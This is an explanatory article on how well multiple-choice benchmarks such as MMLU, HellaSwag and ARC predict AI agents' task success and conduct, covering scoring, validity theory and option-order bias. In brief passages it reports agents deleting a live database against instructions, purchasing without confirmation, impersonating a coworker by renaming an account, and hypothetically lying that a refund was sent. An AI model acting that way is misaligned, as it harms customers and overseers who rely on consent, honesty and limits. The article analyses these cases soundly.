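# Do multiple-choice benchmarks predict how AI agents behave in deployment?

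## What the tests are and what they are asked to predict

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions with listed answers, and a language model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Researchers like the format because a computer can mark it and nobody has to judge whether a piece of writing is good. The same models now also run as agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on what they find. A business that wants an agent to answer its customers has to pick a model, and multiple-choice scores are often among the first figures it sees. The business needs to know how well those scores predict whether the agent will get its tasks done and whether it will act safely and honestly while doing them.

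### MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a test of school and professional knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to law, accounting and medicine. Students collected them by hand from free sources online, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. An invented item in the same style:

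> A firm buys a van for 30,000 dollars and expects to sell it for 5,000 dollars after five years. Under straight-line depreciation, how much does the firm write off each year? (A) 5,000 dollars (B) 6,000 dollars (C) 7,000 dollars (D) 25,000 dollars

The right answer is A. Models had matched people on earlier tests of language understanding within about a year of each test's release, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted harder material that people must study to learn. They aimed to measure what a model had picked up in pretraining, the first phase of training on text from the internet and books. They chose multiple choice because free writing is hard to grade. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, got 43.9% right. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and the researchers put expert performance at about 89.8%, an estimate based partly on guesses about exams with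 no published results.

HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. Each item describes a scene, and the model has to choose the likeliest continuation:

> A man has turned his bicycle upside down on the lawn. He takes out the front wheel and pulls the tyre off the rim. He (A) rides it down the narrow road. (B) draws out the inner tube and holds it under water to look for bubbles. (C) waters the rim until the tyre grows back. (D) folds the lawn in half and pumps air into the grass.

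This item is also invented, and the correct answer is B. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built *HellaSwag* from about 70,000 real scenes, taken from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow. A language model wrote the wrong endings. The researchers then trained a second model to tell real endings from machine-written ones, replaced the fakes it spotted easily with harder ones, and repeated the process. Finally, crowd workers removed fakes that sounded realistic. People scored 95.6%, and BERT-Large, the best model at the time, scored 47.3%.

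This effort was a response to problems with an earlier test, SWAG, on which BERT scored 86.7%, close to human accuracy. When Zellers and colleagues hid the scenes and showed BERT only the endings, it still scored 74.8%. Much of its success came from recognising the style of machine-written text, which has little to do with knowing what happens next in a scene.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is the oldest of the three tests and covers school science. It has no connection with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a similar name. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 questions that examiners had written for pupils in grades 3 to 9, roughly ages 8 to 13. An invented example:

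> A metal spoon and a wooden spoon stand in a cup of hot water. After a minute the metal handle feels hotter. Which property of metal explains this? (A) It is heavier than wood. (B) It conducts heat better than wood. (C) It reflects more light than wood. (D) It dissolves in hot water.

The right answer is B. Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI wanted to steer research away from methods that only look up answers. They ran two simple programs on every question. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence stating the answer, and the other counted how often words from the question appeared together with words from each answer. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. None of the neural networks they tried did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set.

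Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and the few ARC questions with three or five options hardly change that figure. A score of 50% is therefore a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to rescale a score, including one that corrects for guessing by subtracting the chance level *b* from the raw score *y* and dividing by 1 − *b*. With this correction, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU becomes 0.25.

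### Turning answers into a score

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Evaluators have three common ways of turning these probabilities into a score.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 on MMLU by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The prompt contains the question, the labelled options and the word "Answer:", usually after five solved examples from the same subject. The evaluator counts the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's choice, even if the model would have written something else. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) describes a model that would have written "Zygote" but is still marked correct because it ranks the right letter above the other three.

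**Full-answer probabilities.** Here the evaluator computes how probable the model finds the whole text of each answer. Let *x* be the prompt and *a<sub>i</sub>* the *i*-th answer, made up of tokens *a<sub>i</sub><sup>1</sup>*, *a<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>* and so on. The length-normalised score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{j} \log P\left(a_i^{j} \mid x, a_i^{<j}\right)$$

where |*a<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of the answer and *a<sub>i</sub><sup>&lt;j</sup>* stands for the tokens before the *j*-th. The model's choice is the answer with the highest score. The division matters because every logarithm in the sum is negative or zero, so long answers tend to have lower totals than short ones. In the bicycle item, ending A has 30 characters and ending B has 70. Suppose the totals are −18 for A and −28 for B. Without the division A wins. With it, A scores −0.60 and B scores −0.40, and the model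 gets the question right.

Evaluators measure length in different units. Qian and colleagues count characters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe versions that count tokens or bytes. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, prescribes dividing by characters for HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC's Easy Set when the evaluator scores full answers. For ARC's Challenge Set, it instead prescribes subtracting the log-probability that the answer would have without the question. Dividing by length does not fully remove its influence. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports a visible correlation between length and score on HellaSwag even after division by bytes.

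An evaluator can have the model write its answer, then read the letter from the text. Mai and Liang (2024) adopted this method for HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* because several companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. Anthropic's Claude 3 models replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang instructed them to answer with a single letter. Biderman and colleagues warn that, without the code that extracts the answers, outsiders cannot tell whether a model chose the wrong answer or failed to follow the format.

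The scoring method can change which of two models scores higher. Hugging Face ran several models on MMLU with three different programs. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 63.6% to 55.8% on letter probabilities and by 63.7% to 57.1% on written letters, but Falcon-40B won by 52.7% to 48.8% on full answers (with the letter included in the text). Biderman and colleagues found similar changes on ARC's Challenge Set. When they switched from full answers to letters, Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4%, while the weaker GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is close to guessing. The letter format requires a model to match its choice to a label, and smaller or older models may not do this well even where they have some of the knowledge. An MMLU score is therefore hard to compare with others unless its method is reported. The wording of the items, the order of the options and errors in the answer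 keys can also affect results.

### From research instrument to sales figure

When ARC and HellaSwag came out in 2018 and 2019, researchers normally trained a model on some of a test's questions and examined it on the rest. This changed in 2020 with GPT-3, which could attempt a test from a prompt alone, and OpenAI's researchers adapted ARC to that setting. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the most popular free software for running such tests, say that the field "retrofitted" many older benchmarks in this way, and that it is unclear whether the tests are valid when used this way. MMLU needed less adapting because its makers designed it for prompted models.

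Once one program could run every test on every open model, people began publishing rankings of the models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, used the program for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their results on four tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. Two million people visited the leaderboard in a year, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a DeepLearning.AI article about its later overhaul.

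Developers put the same numbers in their announcements, and Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements as well as scorecards. Mai and Liang wrote in 2024 that MMLU scores featured prominently in the evaluation of virtually all language models. They also showed that developers sometimes compared scores obtained in different ways. When Google presented Gemini Ultra, it set the model's 90.04% on MMLU beside a lower figure for GPT-4. Gemini's score came from an elaborate procedure in which it reasoned in writing before answering, and GPT-4's did not. With the ordinary five-example prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, less than the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

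### An agent at work

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Under the shop's rules, faulty goods qualify for a refund within 30 days of delivery. The agent must check who the customer is and get the customer to agree to the amount before sending the money back to the card that paid. The agent's *role* is this job together with its instructions, users, tools and rules. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to all this and gives it its tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026), a guide for companies that build agents, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

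A customer writes that her kettle leaks and she wants her 40 dollars back. The harness passes her message to the model, along with the rules and a list of tools. The model asks for her order number and postcode. When she answers, it requests a search of the order database. The harness runs the search and returns the record, which shows a delivery twelve days ago. The model checks the date against the 30-day rule and offers to refund 40 dollars to her original card. It calls the refund tool only after she agrees. Once the payment system reports success, the model tells her the refund is on its way and stops.

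*Task success* is whether the agent achieved what it was asked to do, which here means a refund of the right amount, on the right card, in the shop's records. *Conduct* is how the agent acted while working: whether it checked her identity, waited for her consent and told her the truth. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. If it sends the 40 dollars without waiting for her consent, it has succeeded at the task but broken a rule. If the payment system is down, an agent that admits this and passes the case to a member of staff has failed at the task but behaved well. An agent that instead says the money is on its way has failed at the task and lied.

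Some tests of agents record only the result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, tools and a written policy, and uses a language model to play the customer. A run passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it violates the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Anthropic's guide sketches a refund test that catches some policy violations. It checks whether the records show a processed refund, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, and whether the refund was 100 dollars or less.

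Test designers need to define success carefully. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen. The test marked this as a failure. Results also depend on how many attempts count. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, completed about 61% of Yao and colleagues' shop tasks on a single try, but the chance that it would complete the same task eight times in a row was about 25%. A shop with thousands of customers may care more about the lower figure.

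Real incidents are part of the case for measuring conduct separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They measure how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm the violations do. They keep both measures out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still look good on average. Their measures cover accidents and broken rules, but not every kind of dishonesty or every response to a harmful request, which are also part of conduct.

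### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests for people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out ideas that researchers now apply to AI. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Whether MMLU measures understanding, for example, is a question of construct validity. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that matters. Cronbach and Meehl describe the usual way to check this, which is to give people the test, measure the outcome independently for the same people, and compute the correlation. For AI, the subjects are models, and the outcome might be the share of refunds that each one handles correctly.

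A test can have one kind of validity without the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability fairly well because both increase with age, but it doesn't measure reading ability. Conversely, an excellent test of anatomy might not predict how an agent handles refunds.

Validity also depends on the claim a score is used to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its results are reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because that claim is further from what was measured. Similarly, a score of 88% on MMLU is reasonable evidence that a model will do well on other exam questions, weaker evidence that it will complete refunds, and weaker still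 that it will wait for the customer's consent when nobody is checking.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, drew one connection between the test and conduct. They wrote that legal understanding is necessary for understanding and following rules and regulations, and they found it worrying that GPT-3 did badly on law and morality. An agent has to understand a shop's policy to follow it reliably, but it may still break the policy even if it understands it perfectly.

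### Rank correlation

Most studies of predictive validity for language models ask whether two measures put models in the same order. The standard statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is +1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that one order says little about the other. When there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

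where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The following table gives invented results for five models, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | MMLU score | Refunds completed | Runs with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% (1) | 61% (2) | 90% (5) |
| Q | 84% (2) | 66% (1) | 97% (1) |
| R | 79% (3) | 48% (4) | 93% (4) |
| S | 71% (4) | 52% (3) | 95% (2) |
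| T | 62% (5) | 30% (5) | 94% (3) |

Between MMLU and completed refunds, the rank differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Between MMLU and rule-keeping, the differences are 4, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Their squares add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. MMLU would then be a good guide to which model completes the most refunds, but not to which one keeps the rules.

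With only five models, though, two unrelated measures would agree this well about 7% of the time, because 8 of the 120 possible orders give a ρ of 0.8 or more. The statistic also ignores the size of the gaps between models. Model Q would rank first for completed refunds whether it led by five points or by forty.

Either ranking can also change with the test setup. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, under two setups that differed in question format, scoring and averaging. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6 (τ is a rank correlation that, like ρ, runs from −1 to +1), and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other.

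## Why a test score might, or might not, carry over to an agent at work

A shop that picks its refund agent by MMLU score makes several assumptions, any of which could be wrong. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, set out a method for examining such assumptions. As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* summarises it, anyone who wants to use a score first states the chain of inferences from the score to a decision, then examines the evidence for them. *Validation of educational assessments* describes the usual chain. An examiner scores a trainee's answers or performance of a procedure, takes the score to reflect how well the trainee does in test conditions, takes that to reflect how the trainee would do in real life, and bases a decision on it.

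For a language model that is to become an agent, the chain could run like this:

1. The model picks right answers because it has the knowledge.
2. It can use the knowledge when it writes freely, with no options to choose from.
3. The knowledge guides what it does as well as what it writes.
4. Its choices stay good over many steps.
5. They stay good under the instructions and users of a particular role.

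### From a right answer to an action

A model can pick the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. It may guess, the question may have appeared in its training text, or it may use cues in the wording, as BERT did when given only the endings in SWAG. Guessing matters little over thousands of questions because lucky and unlucky guesses average out. Memorised questions and wording cues are a bigger problem because they can consistently favour one model over others.

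Even for a model with the relevant knowledge, a multiple-choice question is easier than a request from a customer with a leaking kettle, because the question includes the right answer among its options. Evaluators can narrow this gap by removing the options and marking what the model writes. A shop that only wants to know which of two models is better can ignore the gap if both lose about as much without the options. But if one model is good at recognising answers and poor at producing them, the shop may pick the wrong one.

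An agent must also act on what it knows. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) uses an older distinction between declarative knowledge, the ability to state facts, and procedural knowledge, which combines the facts with knowing how to do the job. A model might pick "verify the customer's identity before paying" in a compliance exam and still call the refund tool without checking. People usually need the facts before they can act on them, but even a very low score may not rule out a model as an agent, because the harness can show it the shop's rules and let it search for whatever else it needs. The agent then depends less on the knowledge from pretraining that MMLU tests.

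### Errors over many steps

A test question is over once the model has answered. An agent builds on the result of its last step, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. In the simplest account, each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes about 61% of 50-step tasks. An agent that gets 95% right completes about 8%. On a test with one step per question, the two agents would score four points apart.

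A score is therefore a poor estimate of a success rate. But the formula gives no reason to think that scores rank models in the wrong order, because in it the agent with more reliable steps always completes more tasks. Small differences in reliability per step also become larger differences in task success. At 99% per step, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps, and at 99.5% it stays above one half until 139 steps.

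Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to measurements of how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. He proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person, which gives the agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks of about 19 minutes.

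*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that Ord later dropped this view because newer analyses suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish such a decline either. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps in half its tasks and on 10% of steps in the other half, and these rates stay constant throughout each task. It completes 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks. The second ten steps look safer than the first ten only because most of the hard tasks have already failed.

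A model's accuracy on a step can also depend on how long the whole task is. Zhao tested two open models on a task in which a program could check every step, using a short version and one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps in the long version. The largest part of the drop appeared to come from longer lists of material in the prompt. If this holds for real work, a value of *p* measured on short questions is too high for a long job.

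An agent's errors are also not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier mistakes remain in the text it is working from and lead to more mistakes. In a manual count, roughly 20% of agents' failures on GAIA, a test of research questions, appeared to fit this pattern, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. The count is rough because whether a given step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

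Other omissions, mainly recovery from errors, make the formula too pessimistic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that real results depart from the formula in both directions. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five errors has an effective error rate of 1%, so it completes 61% of 50-step tasks instead of 8%, if repairs add no steps. Recovery can also reverse the order of two models. An agent that gets 97% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors completes about 86% of these tasks, compared with 61% for one that gets 99% right and repairs nothing. A multiple-choice test gives a model no chance to see the consequences of a wrong answer and correct it, so the score may not reflect the ability that determines which agent does better.

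*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents fail to recover from errors. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error came a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Every run in the sample had failed, so the figures do not show how often agents recover.

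Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent failed a task that involved no hard questions, and it also changed a company record without permission.

### What a model can do and what it will do

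An agent that can complete a refund still has to do it under one shop's rules, with customers who plead, lie or lose patience. In 1960 the psychologist Cronbach distinguished measures of maximum performance, or what people can do at their best, from measures of typical performance, or what they usually do. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to work in 1988. Klehe and Anderson explain that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up for a short time. On an ordinary day none of these conditions holds, and performance depends on motivation as well as ability.

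Klehe and Anderson tested this with 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up computer prices on two retailers' websites. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students put in more effort, and their results correlated more strongly with their knowledge and skill and less strongly with how much effort they chose to make. An earlier study of supermarket cashiers similarly found that general mental ability predicted their maximum speed slightly better than their typical speed.

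A multiple-choice test is close to a test of maximum performance, because the prompt only sets a question and asks for the right answer. Effort may be the wrong explanation for anything a language model does, but what a model can do is still separate from what it usually does. Task success depends heavily on what the model can do, while conduct depends mostly on what it usually does. For example, an agent needs no special knowledge to tell a customer that the payment system is down. A model could easily pick that honest reply from a list of four and still write to an angry customer that the money is on its way.

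Scores and good conduct might also go together because a developer with the money and skill to build a knowledgeable model may be good at training it to follow rules and tell the truth. A high score would then be a sign of a careful developer, but not if the developer had put its effort into knowledge and neglected the other training.

### What job tests predict for people

A test can also predict behaviour when nobody can defend every inference linking the two. Suppose that larger models with better training data improve at almost everything. A single general ability would then affect both how well a model answers exam questions and how well it processes refunds, so MMLU could rank agents well without resembling their work. Shoe size similarly predicts how well children read, because older children have bigger feet and read better. It predicts very little among children of the same age,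 and MMLU may likewise be less predictive among models of similar size and date.

Employers have relied on general ability in this way for decades. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter summarised the research on hiring methods and put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, which made it one of the best predictors available. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), lowered the estimate to 0.31. In terms of variance, that is a fall from about 26% of the differences in performance to about 10%. A later article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets the old and new figures side by side:

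| Predictor of job performance | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The estimate for ability fell because researchers had been using too large a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people with high scores, its staff differ less in ability than the applicants did, so the correlation between test scores and job performance is lower among the staff. Researchers scale their results up to allow for this effect, called range restriction. They had taken the size of the correction from studies that tested applicants and later measured how those who got the job performed. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing staff, whom employers had almost never hired based on that test. Range restriction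 is usually small in such groups, so their results needed a smaller correction.

Some researchers dispute this. Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued in 2006 that earlier research had underestimated the correlation by about 25%, and Oh, Le and Roth object that range restriction can also be substantial among existing staff. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the employer was very selective and its original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test. They think few of the studies fit that description.

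*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and finds a still lower correlation of 0.22 after corrections. One suggested reason is that manufacturing has given way to jobs in which teamwork matters more. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, find that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability. They attribute this to rising education levels, which filter people before they apply, and warn that estimates of this kind go out of date.

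General ability predicts people's performance even in jobs that look nothing like the test, and written tests of job knowledge predict it at least as well as samples of the work itself. But the best predictors are mostly specific to the job. When Sackett and colleagues combined six predictors, leaving out general ability reduced the combined correlation with job performance only from 0.61 to 0.56. They also report the traditional finding that ability predicts task performance better than it predicts helpfulness to colleagues or harmful behaviour at work, although they think it needs checking against the new corrections. If models are similar, a knowledge test should predict whether an agent completes refunds better than it predicts whether the agent breaks rules.

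There are good reasons to doubt that a test score predicts a model's work as well as it predicts a person's. A model may have trained on the test questions, which a job applicant has rarely seen, and developers can adjust a model until its score goes up. Researchers can study thousands of separate people, but many models are versions of one another and share training data, so fifty models may amount to far fewer independent cases. An applicant also brings the same memory and habits to the test and to the job, whereas a model gets new tools, instructions and memory when someone puts it in an agent harness. Its developer may also replace it with a new version a few months later.

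### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers provide their own evidence on whether scores carry over. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for keywords and found 2,189 candidates. The language model GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and what its makers concluded from the results.

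About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 18.5% relied on multiple choice alone. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. While 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. That comparison is the most relevant to the shop's question, but it doesn't necessarily show that the score predicts anything.

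The counts depend on judgement. When two experts assessed the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define what the benchmark measures.
- Keep other skills, such as following an answer format, from affecting the score.
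- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- State the limits of any reused material.
- Check whether models have already seen the questions.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

One example of an unrepresentative test is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score will not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A shop has the same problem if it tests its agent only on polite customers with valid receipts.

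### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues start instead with the claim that someone wants to make. They first ask whether it concerns something directly measurable (a *criterion*), such as the share of refunds that an agent completes correctly, or something that isn't (a *construct*), such as the agent's trustworthiness.

The easiest claim to support is about the thing measured, for example that a model will do well on new exam questions of the same type. The evaluator has to show that the test covers the subject (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). A claim that a model with a high MMLU score will complete more refunds is about something the test doesn't measure, so it also needs evidence that the score predicts completed refunds or agrees with an established measure of them (criterion validity). Without that evidence,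 the evaluator can argue that MMLU measures a construct, such as understanding, and that understanding helps a model complete refunds. This argument requires an established account of how such abilities relate to one another and to observable behavior, which Salaudeen and colleagues point out often does not exist for AI.

A claim about trustworthiness needs construct validity. The measure should agree with other measures of trustworthiness and should not simply track something else, such as general knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the test. Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They warn that people may take a high score as a sign of broad reasoning ability and replace staff with a system that is only good at structured questions.

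Under this framework, reliable prediction can be enough, so the shop does not have to defend all five inferences. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen on this point. If MMLU scores reliably predicted which models complete more refunds, the shop could use them for that purpose even while experts dispute whether MMLU measures understanding.

Conduct is harder to handle this way, because serious violations may be too rare to show up in a trial. If an agent commits a violation in one of every 1,000 runs on average, a trial of 100 runs will show none about 90% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and demanding stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater, so the same score could justify one deployment and not another. A shop might accept fairly weak evidence for an agent that drafts refunds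 for staff to approve, but require much stronger evidence before letting it send the money itself.

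## Experiments on the questions themselves

A high score is evidence of a model's knowledge only if that knowledge produced the right answers. Researchers test this by altering something that shouldn't matter to a knowledgeable test-taker, such as the order of the options, and checking whether the score changes. A business choosing between models also needs to know whether the alteration reorders their ranking.

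### The order and labels of the options

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when they were all D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores ranged from 60.9% to 74.2%. Falcon-40B-Instruct came last of six models on the original test but first when every correct answer was D.

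The models favoured some letters over others. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Zheng and colleagues found such preferences in 20 models and on three tests, including ARC's Challenge Set. They describe the probability that a model gives to a letter as a product of two parts:

$$P(d_i \mid q, x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\,P_{\text{content}}(o_i \mid q, x)$$

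Here *q* is the question, *x* the list of options, *d<sub>i</sub>* the *i*-th letter and *o<sub>i</sub>* the answer printed beside it. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the correct answer is printed at B and a wrong answer at A. Based on content alone, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.3. If it has a preference of 0.4 for the letter A and 0.2 for B, the products are 0.12 for A and 0.08 for B, and it gets the question wrong. If the two answers swap places, it gets the question right. Zheng and colleagues estimate a model's letter preference by rearranging the options on a small share of the questions, for example 5%, and then correct for it on the rest.

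No real test puts every answer at D, so these figures exaggerate the problem. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options at random, which is more realistic. They tested 11 models on about 300 questions from three MMLU subjects, after rewriting options such as "all of the above" that depend on their position. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth, while the top two models kept their places. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.56. Some of the reordering is probably chance, because several models were within two points of each other and a score on 300 questions is uncertain by a few points.

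Across all of MMLU, replacing the answer letters with symbols such as # and @ gave a τ of 0.69. Other changes made little difference, with τ staying above 0.9 when Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the instructions or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

Newer models are less sensitive to order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-moving test on eight of them in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. The gap between the best and worst positions was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 27 for LLaMA-30B in 2023. The much larger Qwen3-235B still had a gap of 12.1 points, which fell to 2.7 with a prompt to think step by step. Models trained to reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. On a smaller Chinese version of the test, however, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even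 when it reasoned first.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that more accurate models tend to change their choice less often when the options move (rank correlation −0.947). According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only where their accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A gap of three or four points can reverse the order of two models with similar scores but is unlikely to make a weak model look strong.

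### Reading the model's answer

Many evaluators take the most probable answer letter as the model's choice. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether six chat models would have written the same answer. They told each model to reply with a single letter, then used a trained classifier to identify which option the reply chose. On MMLU, the two answers differed for 9.0% of questions with Mixtral 8x7B and for 51.4% with Llama 2 7B Chat. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 34.9% by the most probable letter and 41.0% by its written answers. Both methods ranked the six models in the same order.

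Some of the differences came from refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused in writing to answer any question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, yet the letter method still recorded an answer to each one. A shop's customers would see an agent's refusal, not the hidden probabilities. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reading what the model writes, as HELM does. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more consistent than letter probabilities when the options changed order.

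The scoring method can also make a test look harder than it is. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) compared full-answer scoring on ARC, in which the model sees each answer separately, with a method that shows the model all the options together. On the Challenge Set, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% when it saw the answers separately and 93% when it saw them together.

Some questions make little sense without the answer options. One asks which of several things most likely has the greatest mass, and "puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if they include a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimated that 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set are like this. Showing all the options reduced the difference in accuracy between the two sets by up to six times, so much of the Challenge Set's extra difficulty came from the scoring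 method.

In Borchmann's results for 12 models, Qwen 14B rose from last place to fifth when it could see all the options. The rank correlation between the two methods is 0.76 with Qwen 14B and 0.94 without it, so most of the disagreement comes from that one model.

A change in test method can also look like progress. Meta reported 57.4% on the Challenge Set for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a rise of 35.5 points. Borchmann reran the test and concluded that Meta had switched from scoring each answer separately to showing the model all the options together. When he showed both models all the options, they scored 79.6% and 91.3%, so about two thirds of the reported improvement came from the new method.

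### Hiding the question

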